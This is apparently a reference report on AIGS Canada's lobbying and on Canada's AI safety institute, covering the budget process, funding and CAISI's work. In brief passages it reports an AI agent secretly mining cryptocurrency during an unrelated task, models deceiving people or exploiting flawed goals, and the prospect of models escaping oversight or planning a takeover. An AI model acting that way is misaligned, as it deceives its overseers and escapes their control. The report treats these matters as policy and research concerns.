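# AI Governance and Safety Canada's campaign for a Canadian AI safety institute

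## AIGS Canada, AI safety institutes and how Ottawa pays for a new body

AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS Canada) is a small nonpartisan not-for-profit in Ottawa that lobbies the federal government to prepare for advanced artificial intelligence. It grew out of a community that formed in 2022. Its requests have included a national body to study the dangers of the most capable AI systems and public money for safety research. The government promised an AI safety institute in its 2024 budget, and that November it launched the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (CAISI) inside the federal industry department. It is hard to say how much the group's lobbying contributed, since better-known people also wanted an institute.

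### The organisation

Most of what outsiders know about the internal workings of AIGS Canada comes from the organisation itself. In 2026 its founder and executive director, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, published a history of its first years. The history is frank about failures, but it is also a fundraising appeal that ends with a call for donors and volunteers, and its figures for money and membership are the organisation's own.

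By that account, Canada in the summer of 2022 had a couple of local meetups and a few dozen people who were worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and wanted to do something about it. AGI here means AI able to match or outcompete people in the real world. Tessari L'Allié won a one-year grant to organise these people. It came from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct charitable effort to where it does the most good. In a post announcing the grant, he said he wanted to make Canada "a net positive force on the world stage" for transformative AI. He had a Slack server, an events calendar, some proposed projects and a newsletter due out that week. Mario Gibney, who ran a Toronto meetup on AI safety, became his co-founder.

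Tessari L'Allié and Gibney (2023) dated the launch to 1 April 2023 in *AIGS Canada Announces The Launch Of Its Not-For-Profit*, while the later history gives 4 April as the day of incorporation. They said the group would spend its first year growing its community and lobbying government.

The group's focus on lobbying made it harder to raise money. The founders decided against seeking money from the American foundations that usually pay for AI safety work, because foreign money would have damaged their credibility in Ottawa and because charities could not fund political activity, the core of their plan. They turned to Canadians instead, and a first appeal to 50 community members had modest success. Talks with two large donors in the summer of 2023 produced no funding. The group let its contractors go, Gibney stepped back, and Tessari L'Allié kept working without pay and partly in debt. On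 1 September 2025 the organisation's bank account was empty and it owed a supplier $4,000. A fundraising email brought in $20,000 the next day. Revenue in 2025 was $80,000, double that of 2024, and at the time of writing in 2026 the group had earned or secured pledges for $150,000.

AIGS Canada says on its website that individual Canadian donors fund it. That fits its history since incorporation, but the Long-Term Future Fund paid for the founder's first year. AIGS Canada has also published a rebuttal of an article in The Logic, a Canadian business and technology news outlet, saying the article "tried to frame the AI safety movement as financially motivated". That charge looks odd when applied to AIGS Canada, given its accounts, whether or not it is fair to the wider movement.

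In 2026 AIGS Canada had one staff member, who was underpaid, according to the history. He had a core group of volunteers, including the policy lead, Kathrin Gardhouse, who is a lawyer. More than 700 people had signed up to help. Most of those who turn up can give a few hours a week, and many leave when they find a job.

With so little money, the group works mostly through writing, meetings and testimony. Its main product is a series of white papers, each a short survey of AI risks with recommendations for Canada. AIGS Canada released the first on 18 October 2023 and new editions in 2024 and 2025. It also lists a detailed brief on the AI and Data Act, a federal bill then before Parliament, and submissions to government consultations on subjects such as a voluntary code of conduct and the public service's own use of AI. The group meets with members of Parliament and officials, dozens of times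 in the winter of 2025–26 by its own count, and testifies to parliamentary committees. The House of Commons' *Evidence* (2026) lists Tessari L'Allié as the witness for the first hour of an ethics committee meeting on 26 January 2026, and he also appears in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #29 for Science and Research*. At another hearing, in a transcript on openparliament.ca, the Bloc Québécois member Gabriel Ste-Marie began his questions by reviewing four recommendations that Tessari L'Allié had made to the same committee in January 2024.

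AIGS Canada's one large attempt to reach the public was the Coalition for Responsible AI, which it started to make AI an issue in the 2025 federal election. The group admits that the campaign failed to get public attention.

### AI safety institutes and the Bletchley Park summit

An AI safety institute is a government body whose technical staff study and test advanced AI systems for serious risks. Usually, a developer gives the institute access to a model, sometimes before release, and the staff measure the model's potentially dangerous capabilities and how well its safeguards hold. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute studies how far a model can assist a cyberattack, how reliably it behaves as its makers intend, and whether it could copy itself without permission or escape human oversight. The findings go to the developer, which may fix problems they reveal, and to ministers and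 officials, who would otherwise have to rely on the companies' own claims about what their products can do.

At the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, dozens of governments agreed to cooperate more closely on governing AI. Hemmadi (2024), in *Federal budget to pump $2B into AI compute*, reports that Britain and the United States both announced plans there for AI safety institutes, and that Britain secured agreements for access to models from eight leading developers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. By the following April, the two countries had agreed that their institutes would develop tests together.

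Canada's interest also became public at the summit, where François-Philippe Champagne, then the innovation minister, told The Logic that his office was exploring a Canadian institute. Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal researcher who helped to found modern deep learning, quickly backed the idea. AIGS Canada's first white paper had come out only a couple of weeks earlier. The summit, two large allies and Bengio all lent support to the idea, so the order of events is weak evidence of who persuaded whom.

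Testing AI models is a different job from regulating them. A regulator has powers under a statute to demand information, forbid a product or fine a company. The British and American institutes rely on companies' consent. The Logic reported in November 2024 that governments set up both partly to test models that their makers submit voluntarily, and that the British institute had trouble getting access to systems despite the promises made at Bletchley. Such an institute can find a dangerous flaw and still have no power to stop the release. But a government can set one up quickly, without first settling what the law should forbid.

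Canada pursued AI regulation and a safety institute separately. The AI and Data Act, part of Bill C-27, would have regulated AI, and Hemmadi reports that the government set aside $5.1 million for a commissioner's office to enforce the act. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued, which ended its session.

Both foreign institutes have since changed their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in early 2025, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and says it had tested over 30 advanced models by December 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which shares the initials CAISI with the Canadian institute. Under that name it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI,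 according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* from NIST, the US standards agency that houses the centre. Since the autumn of 2026 it has gone by CAISSI, the name used in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), a report on a new test of models' risks in chemistry. Despite these agreements, the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), although later in the month of that report it released a draft for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

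### From a request to a budget line

A group that wants Ottawa to create and fund something new has to get it into the federal budget or persuade a minister to find the money elsewhere. The formal way to request budget funding is through a pre-budget consultation. The House of Commons finance committee has run one since 1994, inviting written submissions over the summer, holding hearings in the fall and reporting in December with recommendations to the government (Pu 2025, *The Parliamentary Financial Cycle*). The finance minister runs a second consultation in parallel, and anyone may write to either.

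The government has no duty to act on budget submissions, and they face heavy competition. In a 2025 finance committee debate, recorded on openparliament.ca, the Liberal member Ryan Turnbull said the committee had received more than 940 briefs on a single budget, in addition to 83,000 survey responses to the government's own consultation. A submission from a group with one employee therefore has little leverage and little chance of success unless someone in government already wants what it asks for.

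The finance minister then prepares the budget with the Department of Finance, which estimates the cost of each proposal and consults closely with the prime minister and the Privy Council Office, the prime minister's own department. The contents are supposed to stay secret until the minister presents them to the House in the budget speech, but in April 2024 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau toured the country announcing the larger items, including AI, before the budget came out. New spending usually comes with a profile, which lists the amount to be spent each year. A headline sum for a new institute may therefore cover several years, and would need to be converted to a yearly average for comparison with the British institute's £66 million a year.

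After the speech, the House debates the budget for up to four days and votes on it. If the government lost that vote, it would probably have lost the confidence of the House. Winning the vote does not release any money, because a budget is only a plan.

Two kinds of bill have to follow the budget. Budget implementation bills, often one in the spring and one in the fall, enact the measures that need legislation, especially tax changes. For spending, the government sets out each department's needs in documents called estimates, and Parliament then grants the money through appropriation bills. Committees may approve, reduce or reject an item in the estimates, but the House of Commons' *Financial Procedures* states that they cannot increase one. A committee sympathetic to AIGS Canada's campaign can therefore recommend a larger sum for AI safety, but only ministers can propose to spend it.

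For decades, new items in a spring budget also generally came too late for the main estimates, which officials prepare in late fall and the government must table by 1 March. Money for these items had to wait for supplementary estimates later in the year. The 2024 budget, which promised an institute, came out in April under that old calendar.

Champagne, by then finance minister, has since moved the budget to the fall and the economic update to the spring, partly so that more new measures would reach the main estimates in time (Department of Finance Canada, *Government of Canada modernizes its budgeting approach to deliver generational investments*, 2025). The most recent budget, with $142.1 billion in new spending, came on 5 November 2026 (BNN Bloomberg, *CanCon, espionage and Trudeau's archives*, 2026). Consultations now take place in summer (Knowledge Bureau, 2025). The House of Commons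 still describes a committee report that normally arrives in December, which used to be early enough to inform the budget but is now a month too late. Advocacy groups therefore have to make their case by the end of the summer.

A budget may give a new body a name, a sum and a sentence or two of purpose. The responsible department then decides whom the body reports to, what it may test, whether it hires its own scientists or pays outside ones, and how soon it opens. This stage gets the least attention, and Parliament may never debate these choices, because a unit inside an existing department does not ordinarily need a founding statute. An advocate can therefore secure funding for an institute without getting the purpose it argued for.

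### Two possible homes: ISED and the Privy Council Office

Much of that depends on which department gets the job. CAISI went to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department. Champagne was its minister when he announced the institute in the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), describing it as part of a $2.4 billion package to help researchers and businesses develop and adopt AI responsibly. ISED still issues the government's statements on the subject. When Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, went to London in October 2026, it published *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026).

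ISED knows the companies and the researchers, and it has programmes that can pay them. Its job is also to help Canadian industry grow, so an institute there has to raise awkward findings about AI within a department that wants firms to adopt AI.

The Privy Council Office serves the prime minister, the other ministers and Cabinet as a whole. Its *Raison d’être, mandate and role* (2019) includes among its tasks coordinating responses to issues facing the government and the country. Its head, the Clerk, also leads the entire public service. The office is separate from the Prime Minister's Office, which consists of the prime minister's political staff. The Privy Council Office quotes Gordon Robertson, a former Clerk, who called it "non-partisan, operationally oriented yet politically sensitive". A unit there could warn the prime minister about AI and bring in the defence, security and foreign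 ministries without asking another department's permission. Running laboratories or research grants would fit poorly with the office's mandate, which is mostly advice and coordination.

Britain's institute belongs to the science and technology department but also has ties to the prime minister's office. It advertises that office's backing, and its chief technology officer is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. The American centre illustrates the risk of getting too close. It formally belongs to the Commerce Department, but ABC News found that its staff were reporting to the White House, which has raised concerns about its independence.

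## What AIGS Canada asked the government to create and fund

In October 2023, AIGS Canada asked the government to create a central AI agency in the Privy Council Office, its first choice of location for a national AI body. Over the next two and a half years, it also asked for a regulator, a ministry, a large research fund and finally an emergency response led by the prime minister. The list of submissions to government in AIGS Canada's *Our Work* includes no pre-budget submission, and no text of one has turned up elsewhere.

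### An agency, a research fund and a regulator

AIGS Canada's first white paper, *Governing AI* (2023), set out five actions for the government to take by the end of June 2024, about eight months after publication.

One of AIGS Canada's requests was for a central agency, a team of experts that would follow developments in AI, keep the country's leaders informed, talk to the provinces and coordinate the work of federal departments. AIGS Canada wanted the team in the Privy Council Office because it thought ISED and the other departments lacked the mandate to balance all the issues. The team's tasks suited the office's mandate and did not include testing AI models.

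Another request was to spend more than $500 million on research into AI governance and safety. The government would more than double funding for the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, a research programme dating from 2017 and associated with the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity. It would reserve the extra money for work on policy and technical safety. AIGS Canada argued that safety research had to catch up because companies were investing hundreds of billions a year in making AI more capable. It gave only a total, but over five years this would come to at least $100 million a year, roughly the British institute's current budget. The request did not depend on a new institute, since the money would go through an existing programme.

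AIGS Canada also asked the government to improve and pass the AI and Data Act and to set up a Canadian AI Commission to regulate high-risk models. Its other two requests were for a national conversation about AI and more support for international efforts. Canada would lead discussion of global bodies modelled on the European physics laboratory CERN, the UN's climate science panel and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

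About two weeks later, AIGS Canada (2023) set out a detailed design for the commission in a brief to the House of Commons industry committee dated 3 November. The group proposed a permanent Canadian AI safety and ethics commission, modelled on the country's nuclear safety regulator, with at least 50 staff and the power to issue orders and make regulations. AIGS Canada thought the AI and data commissioner in the government's bill would be inadequate.

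What the commission could do to a developer would depend on the risk of the system:

- Some systems would be illegal by default, such as AI able to design weapons of mass destruction. The moratorium on them could end only case by case, on proof beyond reasonable doubt that a system was safe.
- General-purpose systems with high risks, such as chatbots able to write malware, would need a licence. Their developers would have to report incidents, undergo audits, meet safety and security standards and consult the public before release.
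- High-risk systems with a single purpose, such as hiring algorithms, would face the rules that the government already planned for "high-impact" systems.
- Everything else, including Netflix's recommendations, would be exempt.

The commission would run the licensing system, choose the safety standards, investigate incidents and offer recourse to people harmed by AI. Breaking the licensing rules could be a crime, and AIGS Canada wanted the criminal penalties to cover people who distribute the weights of a high-risk model, the learned numbers needed to run a copy of it. Unlike the British and American institutes, the commission would be able to refuse permission to build or release a model.

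AIGS Canada wanted to put this powerful regulator in ISED, even though it had just passed over that department for the central agency. It acknowledged a conflict of interest with ISED's job of promoting innovation but considered the department the best place available because no other was as directly connected to the technology sector. It also considered making the regulator an office of Parliament but decided that this would make coordination with the rest of government slower and harder. To keep ISED from dominating the commission, cabinet would appoint the commission's leaders for their expertise, and they would include representatives of the Privy Council Office, the public safety and foreign ministries, the Treasury Board Secretariat and the privacy commissioner. So at this stage AIGS Canada could accept ISED as a host if the body had enough power and independence.

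AIGS Canada told the committee that it would first present what was needed to protect Canadians and then work with members on compromises. Tessari L'Allié kept to the larger plan when he testified in January 2024. In his opening statement, which appears in AIGS Canada's *“Canada’s on us” L’Allié delivers moving oral testimony on Bill C-27*, he again called for a central AI agency and for investment in governance and safety research, but this time he did not specify an amount. He said the matter was urgent because many leading experts expected human-level AI in as little as two to five years, and engineers at the leading companies had told his group there was a 5–10% chance of it in 2024.

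On 1 March 2024, after the minister had proposed amendments to the bill, AIGS Canada offered a compromise in *Feedback on the Minister’s amendments and updated recommendations* (2024). The group still preferred a commission. If that was too big a change, it wanted the AI and data commissioner to be able to make regulations without waiting for cabinet, which it considered too slow and too political. An oversight office based in Parliament, an independent minister of AI, or both would then monitor the commissioner and the industry minister.

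AIGS Canada also welcomed an amendment that would have let the commissioner enter a company's premises, access its AI systems and test them. Before the April 2024 budget, this was the closest AIGS Canada came to supporting a government body that tests AI, although the testing would have been compulsory and part of enforcing a law.

In these recommendations, AIGS Canada asked for a coordinating team at the centre of government, a regulator with the power to refuse approval, and research money. It did not ask for an AI safety institute by name. The research money overlaps most with what CAISI later did, but a fund for researchers is different from a public institute with its own staff. The published record before the budget therefore supports the claim that AIGS Canada pressed for more government work on AI safety, but not the claim that it proposed the institute.

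### A ministry and a bigger job for the institute

AIGS Canada first included the institute in its requests in June 2024, two months after the government had promised it. In the second edition of its white paper, *Governing AI* (2024), the group again asked for more than $500 million for technical and policy research, but now wanted the new institute to coordinate it. This was over ten times the $50 million planned for the institute, which AIGS Canada considered insufficient, and about a fifth of the $2.4 billion AI package in the budget. The group asked the government to increase the package and focus it on safety, so some of the $500 million might have come from money already promised.

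AIGS Canada also asked for more than 20% of the government's proposed AI Compute Access Fund to go to research on the safety of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The fund was meant to help Canadian researchers and companies pay for computing power. Experiments on large models need a lot of expensive chips, so a researcher who has a grant for salaries but no access to computing power may be unable to do them. This request was probably easier to meet than the one for $500 million, because it drew on a planned fund instead of requiring a new one.

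A Ministry of AI replaced the central agency on the list. The ministry would take over the agency's tasks of monitoring AI, informing leaders, talking to the provinces and coordinating federal action. It would also house the AI regulators, including the AI and data commissioner, and its minister would represent AI issues in Cabinet. AIGS Canada had already mentioned a ministry as a fallback in both of its briefs on the bill.

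A unit in the Privy Council Office is close to the prime minister but has no minister of its own to defend its budget. A ministry has its own minister but has to coordinate departments whose ministers are of equal rank. AIGS Canada made the change mainly because it saw a need for a direct voice at Cabinet. It also wanted to move AI regulation out of ISED, where it had been willing to put a commission seven months earlier.

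AIGS Canada wanted all this done by the end of June 2025. It also wanted Canada to host talks on global AI governance during its G7 presidency that year. It warned that there was no time to drop the AI and Data Act and bring it back later, but the bill lapsed in January 2025.

In September 2024, AIGS Canada followed up with a submission to the consultation on the compute fund. Its announcement, *AIGS advises on AI Compute Allocation* (2024), mentions three recommendations on the fund's implications for AI safety without listing them. Two months later, the Government of Canada launched CAISI.

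### An emergency response led by the prime minister

Canada had both an institute and a minister for AI by October 2025, when the third white paper came out. *Preparing for the AI Crisis* (Tessari L’Allié, 2025) listed CAISI among the most forward-looking steps Canada had taken, but did not ask for an increase in the institute's budget or powers or mention it in the four recommendations. The paper also dropped the earlier request for $500 million and kept only a request to invest in research on governing AGI, without specifying an amount.

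His reasoning had changed because his estimate of the time left had changed. He thought that leading companies could build smarter-than-human AI in as little as one to three years, and that governments might have less than 18 months to put global solutions in place. He also thought that no country could protect its citizens alone. He called the British institute's audits of frontier models and the European Union's rules for them "at best a partial solution". By that reasoning, a larger Canadian institute would also be a partial solution.

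He wanted the government to act on the four recommendations by the third quarter of 2026. The first was a permanent task force on AGI, chaired by the prime minister and involving key ministers, opposition leaders and the provincial premiers. It would also reconsider the priority of any government project that AGI was likely to disrupt. AIGS Canada's white papers had assigned coordination to increasingly senior people, from a team of officials in 2023 to a cabinet minister in 2024 and the prime minister in 2025. A task force costs little and may need no new law, but it needs a great deal of the prime minister's attention, which may be harder to get than money.

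The second recommendation was for Canada to start global talks and host a summit by early 2026, then only a few months away. The summit would discuss whether to attempt a worldwide pause in AGI development or an international project to build AGI, which Tessari L'Allié called a "CERN for AGI". He did not commit to either, and acknowledged that a pause would need more cooperation, verification and enforcement than the world had ever managed.

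The United States and China might refuse, but he argued that the crisis might make rivals willing to talk, because every country could lose control of an AGI it built and would face mass unemployment. This works only if both governments believe they could lose control. A government that expected to keep control would have a strong reason to race because, according to the white paper itself, whoever builds AGI first may gain a decisive advantage and be able to stop its rivals.

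The other two recommendations were to make Canada more resilient and to consult the public. The resilience recommendation included domestic computing capacity, protection of critical infrastructure, preparation for falling income tax revenue, mandatory labels on AI output and a ban on unacceptable capabilities.

When Tessari L'Allié presented these ideas to the House of Commons ethics committee in January 2026, Mr. Barrett, a Conservative member, asked which specific risks justified such urgent action. Tessari L'Allié named chatbots that had talked teenagers into suicide, job losses among the young, scams and cyberattacks. He conceded that these alone did not justify a response by the whole of government, but said they mattered because of where AI was heading. The case for the task force thus depends on a forecast, and someone who expects slower progress could accept all of his present-day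 evidence and still reject his plan.

He also told the committee that the white paper did not openly call for much new regulation, because a good rule for today's AI might be out of date within a month. He recommended quick and simple measures, such as banning deepfakes and requiring labels, and more resources for existing regulators. These recommendations were very different from the licensing commission of 2023.

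Six weeks later he asked for something much stronger. On 9 March 2026 he told the House of Commons industry committee that AI development was now a national security emergency because of a jump in the abilities of AI agents, which can work on a computer for hours towards a goal with little supervision. He cited hackers who had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from the Mexican government, and an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that had secretly mined cryptocurrency while working on an unrelated task.

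He again called for coordination across cabinet, parties and provinces, and for global talks that could prepare a treaty for the United States and China to sign later. The demands for action at home were mostly new:

- an immediate moratorium on the latest generation of AI agents;
- monitoring of agents on Canadian networks, with the help of AI companies, data centres and internet providers;
- plans for the national security agencies to contain and shut down agents that malfunction or that someone uses as a weapon;
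- joint exercises to prepare for large attacks and failures of critical infrastructure.

He gave no budget for any of this and did not say which body should do the monitoring. He mentioned CAISI, a possible candidate, only when a member asked about progress since 2024, and listed it among some "baby steps in the right direction".

The moratorium is hard to reconcile with his white paper, which warned that countries that paused alone would be at the mercy of those that did not. He may have meant it mainly as protection against agents operating in Canada. A national ban could reduce their legal use there but would not stop foreign companies from building them or criminals abroad from using them.

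Another witness at the hearing only partly supported him. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who had led a team at Anthropic that tested its models for hidden agendas, agreed that very capable models raised serious risks of losing control. But when a member asked whether safety mechanisms were adequate, he said they were for now, because current models could not plan a long-term takeover. He thought models that could were probably six to 18 months away. That supports urgent preparation more than an immediate ban. Asked about a task force under the prime minister, Duvenaud said he had not thought much about it, though the government would need expertise on call.

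### The demands by year

| Date | Body | Tasks and powers | Money | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Central AI agency in the Privy Council Office; Canadian AI Commission | Agency to monitor AI and coordinate government; commission to regulate high-risk models | More than $500 million for governance and safety research | End of June 2024 |
| November 2023 | AI safety and ethics commission at ISED, with at least 50 staff | Licences, orders, regulations and investigations | No sum for the commission | With the AI and Data Act |
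| March 2024 | The same commission, or a stronger AI and data commissioner | Power to make regulations, with added oversight | No sum | With the AI and Data Act |
| June 2024 | Ministry of AI | House the regulators, monitor AI and coordinate government | More than $500 million for research coordinated by the new institute; more than 20% of the AI Compute Access Fund | End of June 2025 |
| October 2025 | Permanent AGI task force chaired by the prime minister | Coordinate ministers, opposition leaders and premiers | No sum | Summit by early 2026; all four actions by the third quarter of 2026 |
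| March 2026 | Emergency response across government | Moratorium on the latest AI agents; monitoring, defence and shutdown plans | No sum | Moratorium immediately |

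## From the 2024 budget promise to a working institute

Canada launched its AI safety institute a year after a minister said his office was exploring the idea. François-Philippe Champagne made the remark at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Yoshua Bengio responded that an institute could help "keep Canada in the lead in AI", as Hemmadi reported. The government has made a similar case ever since, arguing that studying the dangers of AI will keep Canada prominent in the field and make people more willing to use the technology.

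### The promise of $50 million

On 7 April 2024, nine days before the budget, Trudeau announced the institute at the Montreal offices of Scale AI, a federally backed group that subsidises companies' AI projects. Bengio looked on. The institute was one item in a $2.4 billion package, which the Prime Minister of Canada broke down as follows:

- $2 billion for computing power, including the AI Compute Access Fund;
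- $200 million for AI start-ups and for the use of AI in sectors such as farming and health care;
- $100 million to help small and medium-sized businesses build AI products;
- $50 million to retrain workers whose jobs AI may disrupt;
- $50 million for the safety institute;
- $5.1 million for the office that would enforce the AI and Data Act.

The institute got $50 million over five years, an average of $10 million a year. That was about 2% of the package and a fortieth of what the government set aside for computing power, which Canadian AI executives had been calling for, according to Hemmadi. The announcement described the institute's purpose only in general terms, as helping Canada understand and protect against the risks of "advanced or nefarious AI systems". It did not name a host department or a launch date.

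Canada became a founding member of an international network of AI safety institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, although it did not yet have its own institute. That month it also announced a partnership with Britain on the science of AI safety. Champagne launched CAISI in Montreal on 12 November, seven months after the budget and eight days before the network's first meeting, in San Francisco. The timing suggests that the government treated the meeting as a deadline.

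### An office, a research charity and a federal laboratory

CAISI consists of an office in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) and two research programmes that other bodies run. ISED's *Question Period Note* (2024), a briefing for the minister to use in the House of Commons, describes this arrangement as a way to use existing resources and partnerships. The ISED office oversees the research agenda, coordinates policy and deals with foreign institutes.

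More than half the money, $27 million, goes to CIFAR, the research charity that already ran the national AI strategy. The money funds research that scientists propose and lead themselves. Brooks (2024), in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*, describes a council that guides the programme, with members from CIFAR, the National Research Council of Canada (NRC) and the country's three national AI institutes: Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. CIFAR took its initial research priorities from an international scientific report on AI safety led by Bengio, who had publicly backed the institute and was advising the government.

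The NRC, a federal research agency, runs projects that the government chooses. These cover priorities such as cybersecurity and national security, and joint work with other countries' institutes. If CIFAR's $27 million comes out of the $50 million, as the official descriptions imply, the NRC and the ISED office share the remaining $23 million over five years.

The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (CAISI) says on its website that it aims to "advance the science of AI safety" so that governments can understand the risks of advanced AI and act on them. These risks range from impersonation and fraud to AI systems that are dangerous in themselves or hinder human oversight. CAISI also offers guidance to developers, users and the public. Its mandate is broad, so the people running it have had to choose where to start. *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* (Hemmadi,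 2024) reports that CIFAR's Elissa Strome saw bias and AI-generated disinformation as urgent, but also thought that CAISI "can't ignore" existential risks.

The institute's mandate includes testing models, but at the launch a senior official told Hemmadi that the government was still deciding which risks to test for and whether to seek access to models before release.

CAISI does research and gives advice, and the government has announced no legal powers for it. Like the British and American institutes, it cannot compel a company to submit a model or hold back a release. Melika Carroll of Cohere, a Toronto company that builds large language models, told Hemmadi that testing takes start-ups' time and resources, and that they would be more likely to take part if the tests focused on what customers care about, such as privacy, security and bias. Those are reasonable things to test, but companies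 that can refuse a test can also steer the institute away from questions they would prefer to avoid.

The government originally planned for a regulator to work alongside CAISI. At the launch, it described the institute as complementing the proposed AI and Data Act. The bill lapsed two months later, and Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, has since said the government does not plan to revive it, according to BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*.

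### What CAISI has done since

On 6 March 2025 the government created a Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group to advise it and CAISI on AI risks. Two of the group's members came from the Schwartz Reisman Institute, a University of Toronto centre that studies technology and society. They were David Lie and David Duvenaud, who testified alongside Tessari L'Allié a year later.

Research grants make up much of CAISI's visible work. Davidson (2026) reports in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* that CIFAR awarded $2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025. That is about 9% of its $27 million, which would come to $5.4 million a year if spent evenly over five years. CIFAR may have started slowly, or it may have spent some of the money elsewhere, such as on the staff scientists it was supposed to help the three institutes hire.

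Ten of the projects are funded by small grants for high-risk, high-reward research, and the other two are longer collaborations. One collaboration deals with AI-generated evidence in the justice system, and the other with AI models that work poorly for speakers of some dialects. Davidson also singles out work at Mila on protecting vulnerable users of companion chatbots, and a tool to help civil society groups detect disinformation campaigns. Most of these examples concern harms that AI already causes, in line with Strome's priorities at the launch.

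The grants moved closer to AIGS Canada's main worry, loss of control over very capable AI, when CAISI joined the Alignment Project. The project, led by Britain's AI Security Institute, funds research on making advanced AI behave as people intend. In July 2025, CAISI pledged $1 million of the $29 million committed by an international group of funders. The money goes through CIFAR to researchers in Canada, although BetaKit's headline describes it as a pledge to the British institute. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) lists four projects that each receive $165,000 for one year, $660,000 in all, with the possibility of a second year.

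In one of the four projects, Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta is working on how to estimate very low failure rates in language models. A model whose safeguards fail once in many millions of conversations may pass every ordinary test but could still fail often if enough people use it. In another, her colleague Linglong Kong is studying whether further training can reliably correct a model that starts to deceive people or exploit flaws in its goals after release.

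The NRC had begun 13 projects by late 2025, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025). Their subjects include deepfake detection, safe robots, the risks of autonomous AI agents, and new tests for AI models. CAISI had also signed a memorandum of understanding with Cohere to collaborate on research and testing.

CAISI and Australia lead the international network's work on synthetic content (AI-generated text, images, sound and video). They published a research agenda on the risks of this content in July 2025. CAISI also hosted the network's third in-person meeting in Vancouver.

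Much of CAISI's documented work on testing models has also been with other countries. It helped publish joint test results and an inventory of risk assessment tools at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It then joined tests led by Singapore and Britain of how models behave in different languages, contributing Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. Testing in several languages matters because developers may check a model's safeguards much more thoroughly in English. In Canada, the Vector Institute assessed the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading models as part of the CIFAR programme.

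The institute's most prominent assignment followed a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that killed eight people, six of them children, on 10 February 2026. OpenAI had earlier banned the shooter from ChatGPT over worrying interactions but had not told the police, and the shooter had got around the ban with another account. Solomon met OpenAI's chief executive in March, and the government said he would ask CAISI to examine the company's model and give his office technical advice. On 10 April he said the institute now had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*).

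This is the clearest known case of CAISI getting inside information from a leading AI company. It followed eight deaths and the minister's warning that OpenAI must protect children "or the hammer comes down", so it is weak evidence of what CAISI could obtain in ordinary circumstances. It is unclear how much of the review concerned the model itself rather than the company's rules for dealing with dangerous users. CAISI's website does not list the report. The only item under its findings and best practices is a blog post of 8 July 2026 on what information evaluators should share, which CAISI describes as its first.

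### A second $50 million

On 4 June 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a national AI strategy called AI for All. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2026) promises $50 million to "expand the capabilities" of CAISI. The institute would use the money to track emerging risks, advance technical research and carry out "transparent evaluations" of AI models.

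The sum for CAISI is the same as in the 2024 budget, and the strategy does not specify whether the money is new or how many years it covers. It does describe $700 million for computing power as "additional", and $50 million for the government's job-matching site as money over five years from the 2025 budget.

Even so, the money is probably new. The government writes that it "will invest" to expand an institute that already had five years of funding, and the old $50 million could hardly pay for an expansion. For programmes it is only continuing, such as AI work at the Standards Council of Canada, the government promises in the strategy to "renew" funding. But this is an inference from wording, and the government may have counted its earlier promise twice.

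The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) said the strategy would introduce its investments and other measures over the next five years, but did not give a sum for CAISI. If the second $50 million is new and follows that schedule, the institute would have an average of about $20 million a year until the original funding runs out around 2029. Swensrude (2026) reports in *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy* that the strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending, so CAISI's share is again about 2%.

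The strategy's other safety measures include work with frontier AI companies on cyber and national security threats, and a certification programme to help people identify trustworthy AI products. The strategy does not assign either to CAISI.

Since then, the government has put much of its effort into international cooperation. CAISI signed a memorandum with its South Korean counterpart in July, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026). In September, Carney signed an international call for control of frontier AI models, and Solomon said he had talked to his counterparts about setting up an AI safety organisation, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Canada and Britain renewed their partnership in October. The Cabinet Office's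 *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) commits the two governments to regular exchanges on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, but only to exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

A declaration Canada signed in November may matter more for testing. Ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, joined six countries in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security and agreed to permit some independent testing of their models. That could help CAISI get access it has no power to demand. However, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) notes that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments, and that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments have not signed.

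### AIGS Canada's claim to influence

In AIGS Canada's October 2025 white paper, Tessari L'Allié wrote that "the top recommendation from its 2023 and 2024 white papers were adopted". Those recommendations were a central AI agency in 2023 and a Ministry of AI in 2024, so he was not claiming credit for CAISI. The government later created something like both bodies.

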